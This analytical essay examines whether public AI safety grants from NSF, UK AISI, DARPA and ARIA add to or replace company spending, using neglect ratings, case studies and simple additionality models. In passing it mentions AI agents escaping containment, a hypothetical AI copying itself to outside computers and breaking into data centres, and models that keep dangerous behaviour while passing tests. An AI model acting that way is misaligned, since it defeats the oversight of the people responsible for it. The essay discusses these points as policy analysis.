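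A further public grant to METR might only replace money from private donors, who are keen to support it. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A grant also can't buy access, which the companies control unless a law obliges them to provide it.

### Scores for neglect

These mechanisms predict which kinds of work companies will avoid, but not how much. A few researchers have tried to rate areas directly.

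Critch rated how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020, and forecast how neglected they would be in 2030. The scores are out of 10, with higher scores meaning more neglect. Critch calls them entirely subjective, and they don't correspond to any amount of money or number of people. A separate score rates how helpful work in each area is for existential safety, which means preventing risks comparable to human extinction.

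| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interaction between people and robots | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
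| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected robustness to attract more and more attention because companies can't sell AI products without it. No customers demand research on agent foundations in this way. Critch estimated that about half the world's progress in that field came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, and did not expect universities to do much more.

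As of 2026, most of the forecasts for 2030 are on track, though they can't be fully tested yet. Companies now routinely train models on human preferences. Casper and Mindermann describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, which gives sellers a strong reason to pay for robustness. Agent foundations has probably stayed neglected, since MIRI announced in 2024 that it would put policy and communication ahead of research.

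The score of 0 for training several agents together is a less reliable guide to safety work. Critch thought such research would mainly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and companies do now run many agents at once. But Casper and Mindermann describe safe practice for multi-agent systems as still being researched. An area can have many researchers but very few working on the part that protects outsiders, and a funder who relied on the area's overall score would miss this.

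Companies can also work on a safety problem without solving it. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside point out that Tesla had collected vast amounts of driving data to make its cars more robust but had not solved the problem.

The series rates areas with one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. It gives the full three for neglectedness to four kinds of alignment research:

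- power-averseness, which aims to stop models gaining more power than a task needs
- honest AI, which aims to make models output only what they hold to be true
- moral decision-making, which aims to make models act ethically
- automated moral philosophy, which would use AI to examine and improve our values.

Hendrycks and Woodside gave rough head counts as their reasons: a handful of people worked on power-averseness, another handful on moral decision-making, and nobody on automated moral philosophy. All four areas also get three dots for importance, so they differ only in tractability, where automated moral philosophy gets one dot and the others get two. These ratings are too coarse to help a funder choose among the three areas with two dots.

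Their comments on individual areas are more useful than the dots. They expected honesty to become less neglected soon because it is easy to explain to other researchers. That seems to have happened, since OpenAI now has internal tests for deception and outside groups are checking them. Power-averseness could make models less valuable to buyers, especially in war. This deters companies more than having to share a benefit with rivals, because they would be paying to make their product worse in their customers' eyes. Companies will probably keep neglecting such work however rich they become.

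### What specialists consider promising

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 responded. Respondents chose areas they knew and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

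| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
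| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

A single rating could change the order. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have ranked third. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, so its high score depends a little less on any one person's rating.

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask respondents to rate neglectedness, one of the three factors in the framework from the first section. But a respondent who took their tractability statement literally would already have allowed for how much money the area had. The statement is about the effect of an extra $10 million, not an extra 10% in resources, and $10 million achieves less where the easy work is finished.

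More seriously, nobody asked whether someone else was about to do the work. Suppose two areas each have a promise score of 20, but companies plan to spend $50 million on the first and nothing on the second. A public grant would probably replace much more private work in the first, and the scores would not reflect that difference. O'Brien and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and test environments for multiple agents as underfunded relative to the risk. They may well be right, but their ratings can't establish it. A funder could use the scores to choose worthwhile problems, but would have to investigate company spending separately.

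Respondents also considered eight areas highly important but not tractable with $10 million in two years. These include protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. This work resembles the slow trials that drug companies avoid, but it is slow partly because it is large, and a rich company could afford it if it expected to benefit.

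More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies, government institutes and universities, worked on the priorities in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Like the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, it favours better tests of dangerous abilities and closer monitoring of agents. But the survey deliberately covered only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, while the Consensus gives equal standing to societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that nobody manages to prevent. For example, its contributors want companies that make DNA to screen orders worldwide. An AI company gains little from paying for this screening, because it protects everyone from every company's models.

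The Consensus also calls for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their safeguards are relatively easy to remove, and a developer can't recall the copies. The developer therefore has limited control over any harm and usually earns nothing from the people who cause it.

Some problems need wider adoption of existing methods more than they need new research. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature but held back by a lack of common standards and adoption. They also say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In such cases, a research grant would do little, even if companies had neglected the problem. A rule, or a grant to help companies adopt existing methods, might do more.

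The Consensus also doesn't rate how neglected each area is, and company employees helped write it, so an area's place on its list isn't evidence that companies ignore it. For example, the list includes AI agents partly because their faults are costing companies sales.

The table below combines these sources. Its entries for commercial motive and for neglect in 2026 are judgements, because no source measured spending by area.

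| Area | Commercial motive (judgement) | Evidence on neglect | Neglect in 2026 (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security of agents | Strong: faults delay sales | Casper and Mindermann call them leading obstacles to adoption | Low |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | Strong: products need it | Critch: 5, 3, then 1 forecast for 2030 | Low, though unsolved |
| Interpretability | Moderate: helps engineers and may reassure business buyers | Critch: 8, 6, then 2 forecast | Moderate and falling |
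| Honesty and tests for deception | Moderate: users notice some lies but not others | Hendrycks and Woodside: three dots in 2022, expected to fall | Moderate and falling |
| Safety of many agents interacting | Weak to moderate: faults may involve several companies | Casper and Mindermann: practices still immature | Moderate to high |
| Independent checks on companies | Weak: a company can give access but not independence | Donors and governments fund METR | Moderate: money is growing, access is scarce |
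| Safety of open-weight models | Weak: developers can't control or charge for misuse | A priority in the Consensus, with no rating of neglect | Probably high |
| Societal resilience, such as DNA screening | Weak: benefits go to everyone | A new pillar of the Consensus in 2026, with no rating of neglect | Probably high for AI companies; other funders uncertain |
| Power-averseness | Weak or negative: may reduce a model's value | Hendrycks and Woodside: a handful of people in 2022 | High |
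| Agent foundations | Weak: distant and easy to copy | Critch: 9, 8, then 7 forecast | High |

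## What have public safety grants paid for?

Companies have strong reasons to pay for robustness research and weak reasons to pay for agent foundations. We can rarely tell from a programme's label which kind of work it funded, so we have to look at the projects themselves and at whether anyone checked that industry would not do them.

### Trustworthy AI at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of American university research, was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI in the early 2020s but had published no overview of how much went to safety. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, estimated the amount in *Trust Issues*, which covers grants from NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

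The analysts searched NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year, and drew 100 at random from each year. They read the title and abstract of all 500 and gave each grant a main research direction. They counted four directions as trustworthy AI. They classed the remaining grants as improving AI's abilities, applying AI to other subjects, or "other", for grants that were not about AI.

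| Research direction | Share of the directorate's AI money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four together | Usually about 10–15% a year |

When the analysts also counted projects for which trustworthiness was only a secondary aim, the five-year share was about 18%. NSF and White House officials increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI during this period, but its share of the funding showed no clear upward trend.

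The yearly figures are shaky. The keyword search caught many grants that had nothing to do with AI, and the analysts dropped these, so each year's shares come from fewer than 100 grants. If all grants were the same size, 2% of a year's money would be one or two of them. The privacy figures also fit badly with the rest. If privacy gained more than five percentage points while the total stayed level, other directions must have lost ground, yet FAS found no trend in those either. Chance variation in small samples is the likeliest explanation. (The summary of the analysis also gives slightly different figures for privacy, from 0.1% to about 5%.)

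Sorting by abstract may also overcount safety research, because researchers write abstracts to win over reviewers and may stress safety more there than in their work. FAS warns that the estimates depend on individual judgement and are neither exact nor conclusive.

Even a perfect count would measure how much NSF spent on certain subjects, not how much it added to what companies spend. FAS suggests that industry may have too little incentive to fund many kinds of trustworthy AI research, but it did not test this for the grants in its sample. Robustness usually received the most funding, and it is also the research direction that companies have the clearest reason to fund. FAS's own example of a robustness project is a method for training an image-recognition model to learn useful patterns instead of accidental ones, which any company that sells image recognition also wants.

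### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF opened a programme devoted entirely to safety. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered universities and nonprofits $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. A learning-enabled system is anything with a machine-learning component, such as a chatbot or the software that steers a car.

The call defined safety broadly. It listed robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events and reliability when people make mistakes, but did not limit safety to these. It also mentioned systems that competently pursue objectives nobody intended, which is an alignment problem, and methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, which is interpretability.

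NSF excluded proposals to make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate on standard tasks, and proposals to defend a system against deliberate attackers. Companies have good commercial reasons to do both kinds of work, so these exclusions probably kept out some projects that would have replaced private spending, although NSF did not give that as its reason.

In October 2023 NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million. Two were about generative AI, and most of the others were about vehicles, robots, power networks or general methods for machines that act in changing surroundings. The table describes four of the 11.

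| Recipient | Work | Who else might have done it (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia | Find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software | Makers of self-driving cars, who can't sell a car that crashes |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Detect inputs unlike those a model learned from | Many AI companies, at least for their own products |
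| Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Stress-test AI that helps to run power systems | Power companies, though much of the cost of a blackout falls on others |
| Harvard University | Develop checks on systems like ChatGPT, with mathematical assurances | AI companies for the checks, but probably not for the mathematics |

NSF describes each project in only a few sentences, so these judgements are rough. The Virginia project may have been worth funding even if every carmaker was doing similar work, because a regulator could use published scenarios to test every carmaker's cars.

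Still, the awards were narrower than the call for proposals. None of the 11 summaries mentions inspecting a model's internal logic, and only two of the awards were on generative AI. If the awards were of similar size, those two received about $2 million of the $10.9 million total, so counting the whole amount as spending on the safety of systems like ChatGPT would overstate that spending about fivefold.

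This kind of drift can happen without anyone misusing the label. NSF wanted precise statements of what "safe" meant for each system and rigorous evidence that the system met them. Engineers who work on robots and vehicles had studied for years how to prove that a machine stays within safe limits, so they could write strong proposals quickly. Few academics had an established research programme on the safety of models like ChatGPT, which had been public for only three months when the call appeared. Reviewers also had to consider each team's qualifications, which favours people with a record in an existing field. A fair competition under a broad label can therefore send most of the money to subjects that already have many researchers, and a subject often has many researchers because industry wants the results.

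Reviewers judged each proposal's potential to advance knowledge, its benefit to society and the quality of its safety plan. The published criteria did not cover whether a company would do the work anyway. The closest criterion was whether the applicants had adequate resources.

A philanthropic funder paid for part of the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which was to pass the money on to researchers. NSF kept control of the awards. Its partners, Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures foundation, could observe the reviews, but their staff could not take part in any proposal.

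If the other $15 million came from NSF's budget and would otherwise have paid for ordinary AI grants, the programme moved roughly $13 million towards safety, because on FAS's estimates 10–15% of those grants would have been for trustworthy AI anyway. If Open Philanthropy's offer of $5 million persuaded NSF to do this, the offer had a large effect. But Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and most of the first awards were not closely related to those risks. It might have supported more work on them by funding a few researchers directly, even though that would not have changed NSF's spending.

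### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set a narrower scope for the Alignment Project, requiring applicants to work on building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human control. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and had backing from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services from the start. It reached £27 million in February 2026, with OpenAI contributing £5.6 million of the increase. Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI.

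UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board selected 60.

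UK AISI's listed criteria did not include whether a company would do the work. The choice of subjects may still have partly selected for work that companies would not do, since many of the 60 projects come from fields such as economics, cognitive science and pure mathematics, where AI companies have less reason to hire. But the institute's three example projects differ a good deal in how likely someone else was to fund them.

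In one grant-funded project, economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Any developer or government could use this theoretical work, so a company would find it hard to profit from it. Without the grant, the economists would probably have spent much of their time on something else.

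Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to make the result of training easier to predict and so easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Every AI company wants faster training, and some may be working on similar methods. Companies have less reason to study whether the method also steers models away from unsafe behaviour, so the grant is most likely to add to their work by funding that research.

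The third recipient is LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Its system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. Companies sell agents, so they are unlikely to build a product around a system like this. Donors are a more plausible replacement, because an organisation with so prominent a founder can raise money elsewhere. (Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.)

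#### What the companies' money shows

If AI companies are willing to pay a government fund to support work, it may seem that the work must add to what they already do. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives this view some support. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing, but that outsiders are often at least as well placed to do theoretical and exploratory work. It particularly wants to support ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working. If OpenAI follows that division of labour, it will not do much of the funded work itself.

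OpenAI also says that its contribution created no new programme and did not influence which projects were selected, but let the fund afford more of the approved projects. At the average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects, which would have been the last to receive money. Without it, the fund might have supported 48 projects instead of 60.

Those 12 projects are an effect of OpenAI's money, but not necessarily of the public money. OpenAI may have given the £5.6 million only because the British government had already found, reviewed and ranked the proposals. If so, the public programme drew in private money that would not otherwise have gone to outside researchers. Alternatively, OpenAI may have had a budget for outside alignment research and would have spent it on similar people anyway. In that case, routing the £5.6 million through the fund added little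 to the field. OpenAI's announcement fits both explanations.

Companies' willingness to contribute also shows that they place some value on the work. This makes it slightly more likely that they would have paid for some of it without government involvement, especially research like Silverstein and Ganguli's that could improve their products. But the sums are small compared with what these companies spend on their own models, so goodwill alone may justify contributing.

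The headline figure also combines public, company and charitable money. The announcements specify only OpenAI's share, which is about a fifth of the total. An estimate of what public money added would have to exclude that share and whatever the other companies and the charities gave.

The demand for grants is easier to establish. About 740 applications received nothing, including 41 shortlisted ones that could later serve as a comparison group. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The delay could reduce what the first round achieves, because an economist who takes up alignment for a two-year grant may go back to other work if there is no further grant to apply for.

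### AI Forge

DARPA (the US defence research agency), the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a US government body that works with companies on testing AI) have a programme intended partly for research that companies lack a commercial motive to do. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The agencies argue that these problems need public funding because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", so industry does not focus on them.

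In June 2026 the agencies were still asking universities to describe their expertise, so the list of challenges is evidence of what the agencies want to fund. The projects they do fund may differ from it, as NSF's did. Granted AI, a site that advises grant applicants, reported that projects would receive roughly $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, that only universities could apply, and that they would have to share their results as open source.

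The agencies apply their test to the whole list and give no figures on what companies already spend. Several of the individual challenges have an obvious commercial use.

| Challenge | What national security users need | Do companies want it solved? (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure containment of agents | Keep information at different classification levels apart | Yes: an escape can cost them customers and lead to lawsuits |
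| Intervention while an agent is running | Correct it without disrupting a fast-moving mission | Yes: business customers want to stop costly mistakes |
| Defence against attackers who adapt | Withstand an AI that probes thousands of times a second | Yes: criminals can attack commercial products in the same way |
| Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Results that others can check and build on | Yes: they hope to sell AI to researchers |
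| Secure learning from a continuous stream of data | Adapt during a mission while an enemy tries to corrupt the data | Partly: the learning would sell, but few customers face such an enemy |
| Finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision | Predict and audit a model's behaviour under stress | Partly: it helps engineers, but they may not need proof of cause |
| Credible measures of resistance to attack | Evidence for officials who certify military systems | Partly: each company gains from a good score and loses from a bad one |

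The evaluation challenge is also loosely labelled. It is listed under interpretability, but its stated purpose is to advance AI that can plan and carry out scientific research. Better evaluation will make such AI more useful and may also make it safer.

DARPA and its partners can reasonably reply that public money pays for the last and hardest part of each problem. A business that wants to contain its agents doesn't need to separate secret from top-secret files, and a company can profit from a fairly secure product long before it could satisfy a military certifier. Public funding for that last part would add to what companies do, but only if the projects really focus on it. If a university team spends its year on general containment methods and mentions classified files only in the introduction, most of its work will overlap with what companies are doing.

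The word "immediate" also makes the test easy to pass. Almost no university research has immediate commercial value, including research that companies will want badly in two years. The commercial value of a problem can also change quickly. Soon after the agencies asked universities for information, the Hugging Face incident gave every developer a stronger reason to invest in containment. The agencies plan to revise the guide every six months, so they could drop or narrow a challenge once companies take it up.

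Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies attended the January 2026 workshop where the challenges were agreed. The companies know better than anyone which problems they are neglecting, so their advice could help direct the grants to work they would not otherwise fund. They also have a reason to nominate problems they would like universities to solve at public expense, since they could use open-source results for free. A simple way to separate these motives would be to ask each company, in confidence, what it plans to spend on each challenge over the next two years.

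One of the programme's aims is to make these research directions less risky for AI companies to invest in. If a one-year grant showed that a method worked, and this led companies to spend $50 million developing it, most of the grant's benefit would come from that added investment, an effect known as crowding in. But if the companies would have invested at the same time without the grant, their $50 million would not be evidence that the grant had any effect.

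A bill in the US Senate would use prizes to fund similar research. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security run competitions in interpretability and resistance to attack. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the authorised funding at $10 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2030. Senators Hassan and Banks introduced the bill on 3 December 2025, and the tracker shows no action since its referral to committee that day. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. With a prize, the government pays only for success, but it may pay someone who would have solved the problem anyway.

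### ARIA cancels an £18 million award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, sets as one condition for a programme that the result "is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Ammann's plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, repeats this condition at the start. In 2025 ARIA gave up the largest single award in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme because it no longer believed the work met this condition.

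The programme began in 2024 with the idea of using very capable AI to produce things that people could trust even if they did not trust the AI. For example, an advanced model might design a controller for an electricity grid and write a mathematical proof that the controller keeps the grid within safe limits. A "gatekeeper" would allow the controller to be used only if the proof was valid. One part of the programme would build tools for describing the grid, stating the safety requirements and checking proofs. A second would train AI to use the tools, and a third would apply the results to real problems.

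ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call published on 25 June, offered £18 million for the second part of the programme, the machine learning. All of this money, nearly a third of the programme's total, was to go to one UK nonprofit. ARIA would not fund companies or universities directly, because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, but they could set up a separate nonprofit to apply. ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

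Two of the requirements bear on additionality. Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders, who would promise to pay only if ARIA made the award. Such promises are better evidence of crowding in than an ordinary contribution, since the funders have stated in advance that this project will not get their money without the public grant. They might still have spent it on other safety work. (NSF did the opposite in its safety programme and prohibited applicants from volunteering a share of the costs.)

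ARIA also asked applicants to measure how well existing tools performed, and to predict how their own work and general progress in AI would change that performance over two years. These predictions would help show how much the funding added. For example, if a team expected scores to rise from 20 to 80, but expected ordinary commercial models to reach 70 anyway, ARIA's £18 million would account for only ten points of the increase.

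ARIA never had to compare the answers. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete showed the same pattern. Dalrymple now expected many of the abilities the award was meant to develop to arrive soon "by default", which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable.

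Shortly before the application deadline, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select nobody. Dalrymple had not realised that ARIA could still withdraw until the technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped. Dalrymple quickly agreed to stop, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

This is an unusually clear case of a funder estimating the replacement share and acting on it. The estimate was informal and largely one director's forecast, although Dalrymple based it on a trend across several models and on outside measurements. It also came so late that several teams had already spent months on their proposals. If ARIA had set a threshold for stopping in advance, such as commercial models reaching a certain score, it could have stopped sooner or known that it was right to continue.

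The forecast covered only part of what the award would have paid for. ARIA had also wanted a new kind of organisation, with strong security and a board whose sole mission was to make sure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Commercial progress does not produce such an organisation by default. ARIA could possibly have funded it for less without the machine learning, but the two were designed to go together, and a well-governed laboratory with little to develop would have been hard to justify.

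### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the money into the first part of the programme, the tools. Ammann, who has since become programme director, describes a free, open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write software and other designs, along with proofs that the results are correct. Ammann says the programme changed because AI was progressing fast and because governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should pass through a gatekeeper. The programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

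ARIA's programme has kept its name, but its purpose has changed. In 2024 it was mainly about keeping advanced AI under control, and by 2026 it was largely about using advanced AI to protect other systems. ARIA explained the change openly, but a list of safety-labelled grants would not show it, because the same £59 million would appear under the same heading in both years.

The tools support formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A normal test runs the program on some inputs and checks the results. A proof covers every input within its scope, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms that each step is valid. The method works but has been very expensive. About a decade ago, DARPA funded a project that used verified software to protect vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the software withstood hired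 attackers' attempts to break in. The project is a good example of public money paying for safety work before there was much of a market for it.

In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple argued for spending more on such tools. AI companies are always looking for difficult tasks to train their models on, and proofs are excellent for this because a model can't easily cheat a proof checker. If ARIA published good tools and examples, companies would train their models on them, the models would get better at proofs, and the tools would become more valuable. ARIA hoped to complement commercial progress, whereas the cancelled award would have duplicated it.

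However, the reasoning that ended the £18 million award also applies to verification. Ten days after the interview appeared, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would soon make verification cheap and common. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that writing proofs suits language models especially well because, if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again. So an outside expert was already predicting that much of this work, too, would happen anyway.

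In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published strong evidence that Kleppmann was right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used free software, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Under ARIA's 2025 call, the teams building its toolkit were not due to finish until August or September 2027.

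These results support ARIA's decision to cancel the award. A general-purpose commercial model learned to write proofs on a huge scale within a year, without the specialised research organisation that £18 million would have created. Part of ARIA's second decision also now seems to add less to what companies already do. ARIA wanted to show that large numbers of AI agents could verify important software, starting with cybersecurity. A company has now done something very similar, partly to sell AI to people worried about hackers.

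Keles (2026) reports in a November blog post, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that the number of verification start-ups has risen sharply and that verification is becoming more valuable economically as cyberattacks become a greater danger. One of these start-ups, Harmonic, verifies programs and hardware designs. Commercial demand for proofs about software is probably much stronger now than when ARIA redirected its funding.

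The October proofs, though, cover only specific security properties, such as whether a test program built from a library can crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. A library can pass that test and still do the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specification, which means stating exactly what a system should do and which assumptions the proof may rely on. They work for a firm that sells verification services, so they have an interest in specification remaining difficult, but the point is sound, because a proof that a payment system follows its written rules doesn't help if those rules are wrong.

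Part of ARIA's toolkit addresses this problem. One group of projects is developing ways for people to write specifications with AI, inspect the assumptions and find cases they had overlooked. Another is working out how to describe systems that mix software with physical processes and uncertainty, such as an electricity grid under changing weather. A third studies how the people who would bear a risk should have a say in how much of it is acceptable. The proofs for 123 libraries replace little or none of this work. Companies may eventually pay for better specification tools because their customers will need them, but they have less reason to work out how the public should set safety limits for a power grid.

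How much the £18 million adds therefore depends on how ARIA divides it. Suppose half pays for AI-written proofs about ordinary software, and companies would do 80% of that work anyway by the end of 2027. Suppose the other half pays for work on specification and physical systems, and companies would do 10% of that. The replacement share would then be 45%, and £9.9 million of the work would be additional. If ARIA instead spent three-quarters of the money on ordinary software, the replacement share would rise to 62.5%.

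These percentages are invented, but ARIA does face this choice. By May 2026 it had allocated all the money for tools but still had some for applications. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs, which teams will build in eight-week stages while a separate team attacks the results. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them. Ammann expects to keep revising what counts as ambitious and has not decided whether to hold another call in 2027. ARIA can therefore turn down a proposal to verify the kind of library that Claude has already verified, and spend the money on a medical device or a water system that nobody has yet written a specification for.

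## When public money enters a field, do companies spend less or more?

One argument about AI safety funding, from the months after the Hugging Face incident in 2026, is that commercial incentives determine how much safety work AI companies want. If a university did some of that work first, a company would need to do less, and the total would stay about the same.

The argument is mainly about charitable donations, but it applies equally to government grants. It covers only work that resembles what companies do, so it largely excludes ambitious research that no company would attempt and methods for checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

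### A simple model

The argument is easier to examine as a small model with invented numbers. Suppose a company wants safety work worth S, and a government pays for public work worth E. Each pound of public work lets the company do s pounds less of its own, where s is between 0 and 1. Then:

- the company spends S − sE
- the total is (S − sE) + E = S + (1 − s)E

If S is £100 million, E is £10 million and s is 0.9, the company cuts its spending by £9 million, to £91 million, so total safety work rises by only £1 million. With only one company, s is the replacement share.

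The company still has as much safety as it wanted, because £91 million of its own work plus £9 million worth of public work makes £100 million. Total spending rises by £1 million, which is the part of the public work that the company had no use for. If the government had instead funded mathematics with little connection to products, s might be 0.1. The company would then save £1 million and total spending would rise by £9 million.

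### Where the model breaks

A company can't cut its safety spending below zero. Suppose a second company wants only £2 million of safety. Because the university published its results, this company can use them too, and they are worth £9 million to it. It stops spending on safety but now has £9 million worth, more than four times what it was willing to buy. The argument is therefore weakest for the companies that care least about safety, whose products may be the most dangerous. But a company that wouldn't spend more than £2 million on safety may not use a published method if adapting it to the company's products costs £3 million.

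The amount of research a company wants can also change quickly. Before July 2026, a developer might have wanted only £2 million of research on containing agents. A £10 million public programme would have replaced all of that spending and raised the total from £2 million to £10 million. If the Hugging Face incident made the same developer want £20 million, the developer would respond to the programme by cutting its own spending to £11 million, for a total of £21 million. The same programme would then add £1 million instead of £8 million.

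Total spending is a misleading measure when there are several companies. Suppose five companies each want £100 million of similar work and keep their results secret. The £10 million public programme saves each of them £9 million, so private spending falls by £45 million, more than four times what the government spent. Yet each company has as much safety as before. Most of the fall comes from companies no longer duplicating each other's work, so lower company spending is not in itself evidence that a grant failed.

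Small grants may not affect company budgets. The managers who set a £100 million budget are unlikely to change it because a university has won £500,000, and may never hear of the project. It is more likely that the university and the company will waste money by doing the same work. Companies would have more reason to respond to a very large programme, or to a single result good enough to replace an internal team. Most grants therefore probably crowd out no company spending, while a few successful ones crowd out a lot.

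The model also assumes that public research never gives companies new reasons to spend. Suppose each pound of public work raises the amount of safety a company wants by c pounds, because it reveals a flaw worth repairing or a method worth developing. The company then spends S + (c − s)E. With c at 0.3 and the other numbers from the first example, it spends £94 million and the total reaches £104 million. If c is greater than s, the company spends more than it would have without public money, which is what the agencies behind AI Forge hope for.

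### Would fewer failures mean weaker rules?

A second argument is that safety research can undermine itself by preventing the failures that make people take safety seriously. Companies, governments and the public become more cautious after a visible accident and may relax if nothing goes wrong for several years. A grant that prevents an accident may therefore also delay a law or extra company spending that the accident would have prompted. On this view, the grant might do little in the long run even if no company would have funded the same work.

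People who make this argument worry most about AI systems that are able to seize power. A failure by such a system might leave no chance to learn from it, so they want governments to act on earlier warnings. One such warning would be an AI that copied itself to outside computers and broke into data centres before its developers contained it. Research that prevented that incident without helping to make later systems safe could even do slight harm, because it would remove the warning.

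The Hugging Face incident supports part of this, since it gave companies stronger reasons to invest in security and made new regulation more likely. But an alarming event doesn't guarantee a good response. Covid-19 was a far larger warning, yet countries might have prepared better for the next pandemic if well-funded groups had had proposals ready. Funding policy work may therefore do more to get laws passed after a warning than allowing extra accidents would.

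Accidents also hurt people, so a funder who withholds useful research accepts a fairly certain harm now for the chance of a law later. It's also unclear how withholding the research would affect future warnings, because a small early failure can prompt work that prevents a larger and more persuasive one.

A lot of safety research, such as evaluation and monitoring, also makes failures easier to see. Left alone, a company might train a model until its bad behaviour no longer showed in tests, leaving the danger in place but harder to detect. This is a reason to fund research that distinguishes real fixes from cosmetic ones.

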